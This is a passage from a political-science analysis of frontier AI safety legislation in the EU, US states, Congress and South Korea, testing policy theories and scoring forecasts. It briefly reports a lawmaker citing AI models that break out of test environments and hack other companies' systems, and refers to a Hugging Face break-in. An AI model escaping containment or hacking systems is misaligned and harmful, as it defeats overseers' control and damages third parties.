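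The election changed the proposals faster than the break-in had. On 19 November Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. It would leave stronger state laws in place, and Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The same day, Trahan released revisions to her own bill that would also let states keep stronger rules.

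Some sponsors later cited the summer's events. Jacobs justified the outline partly by pointing to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Beyer mentioned recent incidents. But these events can't explain the change on state laws, because the FRONTIER Act had included preemption the same week as OpenAI's admission.

The election seems the more likely cause of that change. Until November, any House bill needed the approval of Republican committee chairs, and Republicans wanted preemption in return. From January, Democrats would choose the chairs. In Kingdon's framework, this would be a political window. A rival explanation is that pressure on Trahan had worked. A June poll by the Tech Oversight Project found that 63% of her constituents opposed weakening state AI laws, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting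 State Regulation*. But she introduced the FRONTIER Act after that poll, so the pressure had not been enough by itself.

### The number of veto players

A federal law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. In the Congress elected in 2024, Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to pass most bills, and Democrats needed thirteen Republicans. In California, fewer actors had to agree, and one party held both the legislature and the governorship.

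The veto-player model explains why safety duties did not pass in 2026. Trump had promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. He would probably have preferred no law to a bill strict enough for most Democrats, unless the bill also displaced the state laws. That implies a narrow range of acceptable bills, and Obernolte and Trahan were working within it.

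The model explains 2025 less well. The president supported the ban on state laws, which was in a bill that needed only a Republican majority. The ban failed because enough Republicans disliked it, so counting each party as a single player would have given the wrong prediction.

Passing a federal law remains difficult after the midterms. With 56 senators, Democrats still need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

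### The price of preemption

The dispute over state laws appears in nearly every proposal.

| Date | Proposal | What states would lose | Federal duties or powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Ban in the budget bill | Most power to regulate AI, for ten years | None |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, draft | Power to regulate the development of models, for three years | Safety frameworks, licensed verifiers, incident reports within 15 days |
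| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Power to add duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Similar duties, reports within 72 hours, power to suspend models |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | AI laws, with the extent unpublished | Duty of care, power to block releases |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft | Some laws, including California's SB 53 | Outside evaluators, blocking of a model only by court order |
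| November 2026 | SAFE AI Act outline | Nothing | Safety frameworks, incident reports, emergency power |

In 2025, supporters of preemption offered almost nothing in return for it. Over the following year, the proposed federal duties grew and the proposed limits on state power mostly shrank. A bargaining model would predict this if state laws had changed the consequences of failing to pass a federal law. After California's law took effect in January 2026, large developers had to obey state rules even if Congress did nothing, so a federal law with duties looked less burdensome to them.

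The safety groups also softened their positions a little. ARI had opposed the June draft outright, but in July its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was milder. ARI has also set out a narrow, conditional version of preemption it could accept. There may have been a deal that both sides preferred to no law, but they had not found it by December.

Preemption does not seem to have been the only obstacle. The Kill Switch Act, as Lieu's office describes it, concerns emergency powers rather than state laws, and it did not become law either. Preemption was also the part of the package that the White House had asked for, and without it Republicans have less reason to vote for federal duties. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI outline shows that the parties don't divide neatly over trading preemption for federal duties, since she wanted Utah to be able to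 write its own safeguards.

### Committees competing for the subject

The Speaker referred the FRONTIER Act to two House committees, Energy and Commerce, and Science, Space, and Technology. In September it was still waiting in Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The agency a bill puts in charge affects which committee receives it. A bill that puts the Commerce Department in charge goes to the commerce committees, while the Kill Switch Act, which amends the Homeland Security Act, would give a different committee a claim to jurisdiction.

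Some Democrats proposed a single panel on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, their House leader, declined to rule one out in October, but by November incoming committee chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own authority, according to Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who had not taken a position on it.

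This rivalry is real, but there is little evidence that it stopped a bill. The reports of lobbying date from after the election, and the majority leader, who can bring a bill to the floor, was already leading the Senate talks. Committee rivalry better explains why Congress produced so many overlapping bills than why it passed none of them.

### Lobbying and campaign money

*Capitol Hill Climbing* (Hillier, 2026) reports that eight of the largest technology companies, including Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI, spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025. That is about $130,000 for each member of Congress. The figure covers everything the companies lobby about, including taxes, visas and antitrust, so it doesn't show how much they spent on frontier safety.

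Campaign money was more directly about AI. The super PAC Leading the Future, which opposes state AI rules, had raised over $100 million by November 2025 (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025), in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and more than $125 million by the time Hillier wrote. Public First Action, a non-profit whose major donors include Anthropic, favours regulation.

Money alone doesn't explain the outcome. Preemption failed twice in 2025 even though it was the industry's main request, its opponents had less to spend, and the president was sympathetic. Money more plausibly helped defeat binding duties, since stopping a bill is easier than passing one. But there is no record of which votes it changed, and Trump and several Republican senators had their own reasons to oppose regulation.

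The companies also disagreed with one another and sometimes took inconsistent positions. Anthropic had supported SB 53 in California and the Illinois law. In October it circulated a federal draft that would have preempted SB 53 and let the government block a model only if it persuaded a court that the model created an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, said that the draft could make dangerous models harder to stop than they already were. Anthropic replied that it would change the language on preemption and reconsider the risk thresholds.

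This episode fits a looser version of capture, in which a developer accepts regulation but wants to write it. It also shows the limits of that influence, because the draft lost support as soon as it leaked.

### Parties without a settled position

Most established subjects in Congress have a party line, which lets leaders predict how their members will vote. Frontier safety had none in 2026. Hawley wanted liability for developers, while other Republicans blocked safety bills. Three House Democrats sponsored the June draft, while other Democrats rejected it. Peters, a Democrat, and Ernst, a Republican, both worried about China. Jacobson and her colleagues had found that party lines were similarly loose in state legislatures.

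The lack of a party line helps explain why bipartisan bills were easy to introduce and may also explain why they were hard to pass. A sponsor could find three allies in the other party without knowing whether its other 200 members would follow. Groups outside Congress held more stable positions. ARI, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI all backed the Kill Switch Act, and Encode took the same side in Washington as in California.

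Trump was trying to set the dividing line between the coalitions himself. In September he blamed Democrats for rising concern about AI risk and data centres. If Republicans adopt that view, the SAFE AI Act will attract fewer supporters like Maloy. Unsettled coalitions can't explain the whole delay, though, because the Senate voted almost unanimously to remove the ban in July 2025 and still passed nothing in its place. The FRONTIER Act was also only four months old at the beginning of December. California's law and the EU's Act both took much longer to pass, so part of what looks like deadlock may be the normal pace of legislation.

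## What the cases have in common and which theory fits each

No theory has done well in every case, but some of the failures were on questions the theory was never meant to answer. The table therefore marks each theory separately on the four outcomes. "Supported" means the theory implied the result and the result could easily have been different. "Contradicted" means the result went against the theory. "Silent" means the theory makes no prediction, or one so loose that any result would have fitted. Where cases point in different directions, the mark comes from the case that tested the theory most severely, which is named in the cell.

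| Theory | Reached the agenda | When | What the rule said | Adopted or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | Supported: Kill Switch Act in Congress | Contradicted: SB 1047 | Supported: SB 53 | Silent |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Contradicted: AI Act | Silent | Silent | Supported: Congress |
| Advocacy coalitions | Silent | Silent | Contradicted: SB 53 | Silent |
| Capture, strict version (industry seeks barriers to entry) | Contradicted: SB 1047 | Silent | Contradicted: SB 53 | Contradicted: AI Act |
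| Capture, loose version (firms get their way) | Silent | Silent | Supported: AI Act | Contradicted: 2025 ban on state laws |
| Wilson's typology | Silent | Contradicted: AI Act | Silent | Supported: SB 53 |
| Veto players | Silent | Supported: safety institutes | Supported: RAISE Act | Supported: AI Act |
| Diffusion | Supported: safety institutes after Seoul | Silent | Supported: RAISE Act | Silent |
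| Epistemic communities | Contradicted: British institute | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Policy feedback | Silent | Silent | Supported: 2026 amendment of the AI Act | Silent |

The theories offer no explanation in half of the 40 cells, most often in the column on timing. That is awkward for multiple streams and punctuated equilibrium, the two theories that deal mainly with timing. SB 1047 reached its votes without any of the openings that Kingdon described, and the founders of punctuated equilibrium theory don't claim to know when a burst of change will come. The only mark in favour in the timing column is for the veto-player model, which explains how long a decision takes once somebody has started, but not why they started.

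The veto-player model fits adoption best, and together with diffusion it fits the content of the New York law. Multiple streams better explains where the main duties came from. Nothing in the table satisfactorily explains why frontier safety rules arrived when they did rather than two years earlier or later, unless the explanation is the progress of the AI models themselves.

The mark against the advocacy coalition framework is probably the easiest to dispute. The framework fits the European Parliament's concessions in December 2023 well. The mark is based on SB 53, where Wiener and his allies gave up the ban on releasing dangerous models, which was closer to the centre of what they wanted than anything Parliament gave up. A researcher who defined that coalition's core belief as "developers should have legal duties" would mark the framework as supported.

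### Was the solution drafted before the shock?

In multiple streams theory, the solution exists before the event that advances it. In punctuated equilibrium theory, the public image of the subject changes first, and Wilson expected a scandal. The dates favour multiple streams. The Council had drafted duties for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, and Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft duties before the Hugging Face break-in. California's main duties came from promises that companies had already made.

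The EU's systemic-risk tier is the main exception, because negotiators wrote it a year after ChatGPT. ChatGPT probably also caused the large shift of duties from systems to models. No comparable change to any bill can yet be traced to the break-in rather than to other causes. So a shock can change how far an existing proposal goes, but in these cases the proposal did not come from the shock, and both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047 without one.

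### Did firms block rules or reshape them?

Firms reshaped rules far more often than they blocked them. SB 1047 is the best candidate for a blocked rule, but Newsom may have agreed with the bill's opponents before they approached him. European legislators refused the companies' largest request, that the law not regulate models. The companies had more success with details. Requirements for outside audits disappeared from the texts in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany, and penalties fell in California and New York.

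The enacted rules therefore rely on documents that the companies write themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that both the EU regime and SB 53 refer to developers' own safety frameworks, and that it is still legally unclear what would count as violating one in California.

Lobbying could explain this move toward transparency, and so could legislators' uncertainty about what safety standard to set. Governments that host no frontier developer help compare these explanations, since they have no such company of their own to protect. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined twenty of them, counting the EU as one, and found 136 provisions on evaluating AI, of which 90 rely at least partly on self-assessment. The great majority of the provisions that call for safety testing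 don't specify a threshold, a benchmark or what would count as failure.

This suggests that ignorance matters at least as much as lobbying. The evidence isn't conclusive, because American companies lobby abroad too, and officials in a small market may worry about losing access to the best models. But the Illinois audit also fits the explanation from ignorance, because it checks a company against its own framework, so nobody has to define a safe model.

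### Did results track the number of veto players?

Executive bodies came before statutes in Britain and the United States. Schwab and colleagues found the same order in several other places, including Japan, Canada and Singapore, which built the capacity to test models first and left legal duties for later. Eleven jurisdictions in their sample have an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on its findings, and its enforcement powers come from a statute.

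Officials may instead have wanted to learn about the models before regulating them. If so, duties should follow once the testers have reported. Britain has tested models for three years and still has no frontier bill, which counts against this explanation. However, American pressure may have kept ministers from proposing one.

The number of veto players did not predict how strict the rules were. The EU needed the agreement of more actors than California did and produced a stricter law, while Britain needed very few and produced none. Tsebelis's theory can explain this because its predictions also depend on the players' preferences and on what they lose if they fail to agree, but this means a researcher can't derive those predictions from a constitution alone. Failure to agree in Brussels in December 2023 would probably have lost every side the whole AI Act, whereas failure in Congress in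 2026 left in force state laws that many Democrats wanted to keep.

### Did later governments copy or converge?

Similar rules may come from copying, but they may also come from widely shared norms or a limited vocabulary for describing AI. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026), a study of the lists that governments keep of their own AI systems, gives this warning.

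The evidence that New York borrowed from California goes well beyond similar wording. According to City & State (2025), Governor Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal almost identical to California's SB 53, and legislators then won back some stricter measures. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she threatened to veto the bill unless legislators accepted California's text. Diffusion explains where the text came from, and the veto threat explains why legislators accepted it, so the case supports both theories.

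Tech:NYC (2025), the city's technology trade group, welcomed the result on the day of signing because it reduced the patchwork of state rules. The group had an obvious interest in copying, but its statement doesn't show that it had asked for it.

California and the EU look more like a case of convergence. Both require safety frameworks and incident reports, but they define the harms differently, and California's "catastrophic risk" has no direct counterpart in the EU, according to a comparison by Gomez and others cited by Schwab and colleagues. Likely common sources include the companies' voluntary promises and the campaign groups that worked on both sets of rules.

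Copying another jurisdiction's law also doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass. Chile's government bill, modelled closely on the EU AI Act, has been before the legislature since 2024. Experts whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said that academics, companies and civil society had all opposed it at the hearings, and that the government in office since March 2026 had not backed it.

### The South Korean check

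South Korea's AI Basic Act is a useful check because none of the marks in the table depends on it. According to the OECD, legislators first introduced a bill in July 2020. The National Assembly later merged 19 bills by agreement between the parties and passed the result on 26 December 2024. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires safety measures for "high-performance AI", which a government decree defines partly by training computation of at least 10^26 operations.

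South Korea borrowed its 10^26 figure, and the evidence for this is unusually direct. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release dated 12 November, attributes the figure to "overseas regulatory trends" and cites both California's 10^26 and the EU's 10^25. But the ministry had released its first draft on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. Asia Business Daily reported in September that the figure reflected an American national security memorandum. Biden's executive order had used the same number, though Trump had revoked it by then.

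Korean officials had two foreign rules to draw on and chose the looser one. In January 2026 the government believed that no AI model anywhere met its criteria (Jie 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Four months later, CSIS counted three models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The decree also allows for further risk criteria, which may explain the difference.

Firms changed the Korean rules but did not block them. CCIA (2025), the American trade association that had also opposed SB 53, told the ministry it had "serious concerns" about the draft. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry refused to suspend the duties but suspended fines. The suspension lasts at least a year, after which the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and a company pays only if it ignores an order to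 correct the problem.

These low costs help explain why the Act passed. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) reports that legislators describe 80–90% of the Act as industry promotion. In Wilson's terms, most of the law is client politics, since it subsidizes and supports Korean firms. The frontier clause was a small part of it, so a theory of how safety advocates win explains little here.

Other parts of the pattern fit less well. South Korea has a single legislative chamber, yet its law took more than four years, longer than the AI Act. Its safety institute preceded the statute by only a month, and the statute then gave it a legal basis that the British and American bodies lack. The final vote came twelve days after the Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol, when legislators presumably had little attention to spare. However, the responsible committee had approved the merged bill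 on 26 November, before the crisis began, which makes the timing less of a problem for theories of limited attention.

Legislators introduced nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would tighten the Act by letting the state designate and manage high-risk models on national security grounds, and another would relax the labelling of AI-generated content. In November the government decided to build later AI legislation around the Act, with separate laws only for gaps such as defence (Seoul Shinmun, 2026, *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비*). Under policy feedback theory, we would expect new proposals to build on an existing law, but a government that simply wanted to avoid duplicate laws would do the same.

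### How much the comparison can bear

The table is less solid than it looks. Of the 20 marks other than "silent", 11 come from the AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act alone. Eight of the 20 come from SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which form one chain of events. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, most of those eight might be different.

Nearly all the cases also come from two political systems, the EU and the United States. Both have many points at which a proposal can fail, which favours the veto-player model. That model explains least in Britain and South Korea, where power is more concentrated.

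The selection of cases is also uneven because most are enacted laws, while most governments that have considered general-purpose AI have not imposed binding duties on developers. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in their twenty jurisdictions are in binding law, and that only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide risk assessment duties in force for providers. Their sample is not representative either, and they built their categories partly from the AI Act. Still, their findings suggest that the usual outcome is guidance or a stalled bill, and a comparison of mostly enacted laws can explain little about why.

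The looseness of the theories is a harder problem than the small number of cases. The advocacy coalition framework lost a cell in the table because of one decision about what counts as a core belief, and the two versions of capture receive opposite marks on the content of rules. Splitting a theory after seeing the cases makes the table clearer, but it also shows how easily the theory's defenders could have made it fit results they did not expect.

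The comparison also covers only how governments made the rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considered it too early to assess in detail how the European, Korean and Californian laws would affect companies' risk management or the risks themselves. A theory may therefore explain why a weak rule passed while it is still unknown whether the rule works.

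## Which theory forecasts best

A theory can explain a law well and still be useless for forecasting the next one. An explanation can use facts that came to light later, such as a governor's reasons for a veto, but a forecast must name an outcome using only what people knew beforehand. A rule of thumb with no theory behind it can also forecast well. Someone who predicted that every AI bill in Congress would fail would have been right nearly every time, even with no understanding of Congress.

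### What the theorists claim

Kingdon thought the policy process had enough structure to make some outcomes likelier than others, but that much still depended on chance. Baumgartner and his colleagues forecast the pattern of changes over many decisions but admit that they can't predict when any particular one will happen. Tsebelis's theory makes stronger predictions about stability than about change.

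Most of these theories also make conditional forecasts. If a window opens, a prepared proposal has a better chance, and if the same coalition keeps power, the core of its law will survive. The forecaster has to predict the window or the election first, so such a theory helps only if its condition is easier to see in advance than the outcome. A governor's public complaints about a bill are often visible weeks before the decision, but people may not agree that the national mood has changed until after a law passes.

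### PolicyCast and the one-question rule

*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models forecast whether AI bills would pass. Its dataset, PolicyCast, covers 1,260 AI policies. The test used 99 bills with known outcomes, of which 38 had passed and 61 had failed.

They measured success by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of adopted bills that a method gets right and the share of failed bills that it gets right. Someone who forecast failure for all 99 bills would be right 62% of the time but would have a balanced accuracy of (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, the same as tossing a coin.

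A rule that forecast failure for bills before the US Congress and adoption for all others scored 0.86. A language model given a summary of the bill scored 0.80, even with information on how rarely federal AI bills pass. Adding a list of earlier events that had led to the bill raised the model's score to 0.89.

The improvement came entirely from the 36% of bills with recorded earlier events. Those events may also have hinted at the outcomes. The researchers took them from published analyses, and 229 of the events they kept cite analyses that came out after the bill's date. Analysts writing later tend to mention the events that turned out to matter.

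Their highest score, 0.96, came from a version in which eight copies of a model, each playing a different party, discussed the bill for three rounds before a final step combined their views. The score is not reliable evidence of forecasting skill, because the models had been trained after 64% of the bills and may have already read what happened to them. The researchers removed phrases such as "signed into law" from the summaries, but this does not remove what a model learned in training. They also say that their records of which models and bills they used are incomplete. Elsewhere in the same paper, splitting a forecast among separate agents made it worse, which is another reason to doubt that the discussion produced the 0.96.

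The one-question rule has a different weakness, which is that it does well mainly because Congress passes so little. Of 558 federal bills on AI since 2015, 14 (2.5%) became law. Outside Congress, the rule always forecasts adoption. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047* counted 694 state AI bills in 2024, of which 90 had been enacted by early autumn. The rule would have been wrong on about 600 of those bills, whereas PolicyCast's 99 bills include a much larger share of successes. The rule would also have wrongly forecast that SB 1047 would become law.

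### Turning the theories into rules

To compare the theories with this simple rule, each needs a rule of its own that gives an answer before the decision.

| Theory | Forecasting rule |
|---|---|
| Multiple streams | A proposal passes if it was already worked out and a new government, a crisis or a clear swing in public mood came in the year before |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Nothing major passes unless the image of AI has turned from growth to danger and a new institution has taken up the subject |
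| Advocacy coalitions | The core of a law survives while the coalition that passed it holds power |
| Capture, loose version | The largest developers and their trade associations get the outcome they want |
| Wilson's typology | Duties that cost a few firms a lot fail without a recent scandal, while cheap duties and favours to industry pass |
| Veto players | A proposal passes unless someone whose consent is necessary is known to prefer no change |
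| Diffusion | A safety duty passes if a government of the same kind has already adopted a similar one |
| Epistemic communities | A proposal passes if the government's own appointed experts recommended it |
| Policy feedback | Duties already in force survive |
| PolicyCast's simple rule | Proposals fail in the US Congress and pass elsewhere |

These rules date from December 2026, when the result of every decision below was known. A good score therefore shows that a theory can be made to fit the decisions, not that it would have forecast them.

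The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

Here a rule counts as forecasting 80% if it implies "yes", 20% if it implies "no", and 50% if it implies neither. With eight decisions, a rule that always implies "yes" or "no" must get at least six right to beat a forecaster who always says 50%.

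| Decision | Forecast as of | Result | Multiple streams | Punctuated equilibrium | Capture | Wilson | Veto players | Diffusion | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU negotiators agree on binding model duties | 5 December 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| SB 1047 becomes law | 28 September 2024 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Senate keeps the ban on state AI laws | 30 June 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | No |
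| SB 53 becomes law | 28 September 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU postpones its model duties | 1 November 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | None | Yes |
| RAISE Act becomes law | 27 November 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 becomes law | 5 July 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Congress passes a frontier AI law by the end of November 2026 | 31 July 2026 | No | Yes | No | None | Yes | No | Yes | No |
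| **Brier score** | | | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The veto-player rule is right seven times and wrong once, so its score is (7 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64) / 8 = 0.115. The simple rule is right six times and wrong twice, which gives (6 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 8 = 0.19. Diffusion is right three times, wrong three times and has no forecast twice, which gives (3 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.32.

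The table leaves out three theories because each applies to at most one of the eight decisions. The rule for epistemic communities applies only to SB 53, which followed the advice of Newsom's working group, and the policy feedback rule applies only to the EU's model duties. Each is right about its one decision and scores (0.04 + 7 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.22. The advocacy coalition rule covers none of the eight, because a postponement leaves the core of a law in place, so it scores 0.25. These scores look better than most in the table only because a decision that a rule doesn't cover scores 0.25, which is better than the score for a wrong forecast.

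### What the scores are worth

Multiple streams and Wilson's typology forecast less accurately than a coin flip. The condition each theory depends on occurred, but the expected result did not follow. The ban on state laws had a new president's support and a finished text, and the Senate still removed it. The Hugging Face break-in was as close to a scandal as frontier AI had come, and Congress passed nothing in the four months that followed. Three states also adopted laws without either condition clearly being met. This is a harsh test of multiple streams, because Kingdon's framework was about agendas. A fairer test would be whether it predicts which bills will get a hearing.

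The punctuated equilibrium rule did exactly as well as always forecasting failure, because its two conditions never both held, so it forecast failure on every question.

The veto-player rule scores best by a clear margin, but its lead over the simple rule comes entirely from the decision on postponing the EU's model duties. Companies asked for the postponement, but it was never a bill, so the simple rule was hardly designed for it. Without that decision, each rule is right six times out of seven and both score 0.126. The simple rule gets SB 1047 wrong, and the veto-player rule gets the Senate's vote on the ban wrong because it treats the Republicans as one player.

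Reading the evidence differently could raise or lower the veto-player score. The "no" forecast for SB 1047 relies on what was known of Newsom's preferences by late September 2024. He had taken no position when the legislature passed the bill, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Newsom warned of its "chilling effect" in the weeks before the veto. A researcher who thought that remark too vague would have no forecast, and the score would become 0.14. A researcher who followed the collapse of Blackburn's deal with Cruz might have expected the ban to fail, which would give the veto-player rule a perfect record. But allowing that change after seeing the result would make the theory impossible to refute.

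Most of the forecasts are dated a day or a few weeks before the decision, when the people who could block it had usually made their positions known. When Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, nobody could have known Newsom's preferences, so the veto-player rule would probably have done much worse. The table doesn't test how the theories compare a year or two ahead, when a forecast would be most useful to someone drafting a law.

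### What forecasters said beforehand

Forecasts made before a decision avoid the problem of hindsight. Before the veto, traders in *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*, a play-money market on Manifold, put the chance of a veto at 77% and the chance of the bill becoming law at 23% (17% signed, 6% unsigned).

Newsom vetoed nearly 16% of the about 1,200 bills he received that year, according to CalMatters (2024). A forecaster who used only that rate would have given SB 1047 an 84% chance of being signed and scored 0.71, compared with 0.05 for the traders.

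Some of their reasoning is recorded in an online discussion from when the price was still near 50%, *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*. One participant put the chance of a veto at 80% and another at about 60%. They thought that Pelosi's public opposition to a Californian Democrat's bill was very unusual, that Newsom wanted to be president and would need the technology industry's support, and that an unusual number of Democrats had voted against the bill. This is veto-player reasoning, but the important part, what Newsom wanted, came from knowledge of him and not from the theory.

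The forecasts of SB 53 used similar evidence. In early September 2025, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI and a critic of SB 1047, put the chance of its becoming law by the end of the month at about 75%, as reported in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. According to the article, Newsom had reason to sign because the bill drew on a report he had commissioned and most of his voters distrusted the industry, but he also needed the industry's money. Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* also predicted that SB 53 would do better than SB 1047, because it contained only transparency duties. The organisation is linked to one of SB 1047's sponsors, so it may have hoped for this result. At some point earlier in the year, Manifold's market *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 52%.

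Forecasters were slow on the RAISE Act. *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025), a question that opened on 28 November on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, shows a crowd forecast of 59%, up from about 31% the day before. A jump that large usually follows news, perhaps in this case of the negotiations between Hochul and the legislature.

Forecasters were confident early that Congress would not enact a law regulating AI in 2025. The crowd's probability in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* ended at 1%, and the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that it was already at 1% in July.

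| Question | Forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | 23%, Manifold | No | 0.053 |
| SB 53 becomes law by the end of September 2025 | 75%, Dean Ball | Yes | 0.063 |
| RAISE Act becomes law by 7 February 2026 | 31%, Good Judgment Open | Yes | 0.474 |
| The same question a day later | 59%, Good Judgment Open | Yes | 0.170 |
| Federal law regulating AI in 2025 | 1%, RAND Forecasting Initiative | No | 0.0001 |

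On the three state bills, these forecasts average 0.20 with the earlier figure for New York and 0.10 with the later one. The veto-player rule scores 0.04 on the same bills, but that score benefits from hindsight. The forecasters' average would also be worse if it used Manifold's 52% for SB 53, which scores 0.23, instead of Ball's 75%.

Some forecasts look accurate but are worthless as evidence because the outcome was already settled, or nearly so, when they were made. Polymarket's market on SB 1047 had 519 traders and $554,000 of trading, but the trades that Struct lists price "yes" at a tenth of a cent, so they must date from after the veto. The forecast for the ban on state laws in Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) was 3%, but it had not moved for a month, so the Senate had probably removed the ban by then. The final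 estimate on Schoenegger's Metaculus question, *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (2021), was only nine days off, but the political deal was long settled by that stage.

Expert judgement without numbers also did fairly well. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* drew on three rounds of questions to 24 American specialists in January and February 2025. It concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term and that progress might depend on the states and on voluntary measures. Both conclusions held up over the next two years. The attempt to add a ban on state laws to the defence bill failed, as the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* had predicted.

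Forecasts for 2026 remain open for a few more weeks. Polymarket's traders put the chance of a federal AI safety law before 2027 at 30% in mid-May, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, and at 9% on 3 June, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. Little money backed the May price, so the fall may not reflect any news. The bet also covers more than frontier safety, since a law that only restricted some uses of AI would count. Without a price from after the Hugging Face break-in, it is unclear whether traders thought the break-in had changed the odds.

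### Leicht's three phases

In early 2026, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht published the most detailed forecast of American AI politics, an essay called *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht 2026). He expected deadlock until the midterm elections, then a short window for a federal law soon after the new Congress met in January 2027, which would close once presidential candidates began campaigning late that year.

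Leicht argued that Democrats had reason to wait in 2026, because they could expect at least as good a law from the next Congress, with more of the credit, and could campaign against the industry in the meantime. He thought fewer legislators would be content after the election to have done nothing on a subject voters cared about. He expected the presidential primaries to then reverse this, because a candidate who wants to campaign on an issue has a reason not to settle it. Leicht doesn't name Kingdon or Tsebelis, but his essay combines a political window with a change in what each side loses by having no law.

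The forecast of deadlock was right, although anyone would have predicted it from how rarely federal AI bills pass. Other details were less accurate. He thought the most likely way to pass preemption was to attach it to a child safety bill, but the main House bills paired it with duties on frontier developers. He also assumed majorities would be thin enough for a few ambitious members to wreck a deal. Democrats will have a margin of more than 80 seats in the House, so that danger is now mostly in the Senate.

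For 2027, the main question is whether Trump would sign a bill. Leicht thought he probably would, because vetoing a rare agreement on AI would hurt Vice President Vance's chances of succeeding him. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, assumes instead that the administration would veto anything but light regulation, so only a light bill can pass. Cato would prefer such a bill anyway. But Trump's dismissal of safety warnings in September supports Londono's view more than Leicht's, at least until Vance's campaign becomes more pressing. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

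### Forecasts for 2027

The rules can now be applied to decisions whose results nobody knows. The table covers three questions, each with a deadline of 31 December 2027.

| Theory | Does Congress enact binding duties for frontier developers? | Does another state enact a frontier safety law? | Does the EU postpone or remove its model duties? | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
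| Multiple streams | Yes, since a new Congress opens a window and drafts exist | Yes, most likely under a new governor | No | No frontier bill gets a floor vote in either chamber |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Only if a new committee or agency takes over the subject | No | No | The existing committees produce a law with large new duties |
| Advocacy coalitions | No forecast | No forecast | No removal | A state drops its safety frameworks with the same party in power |
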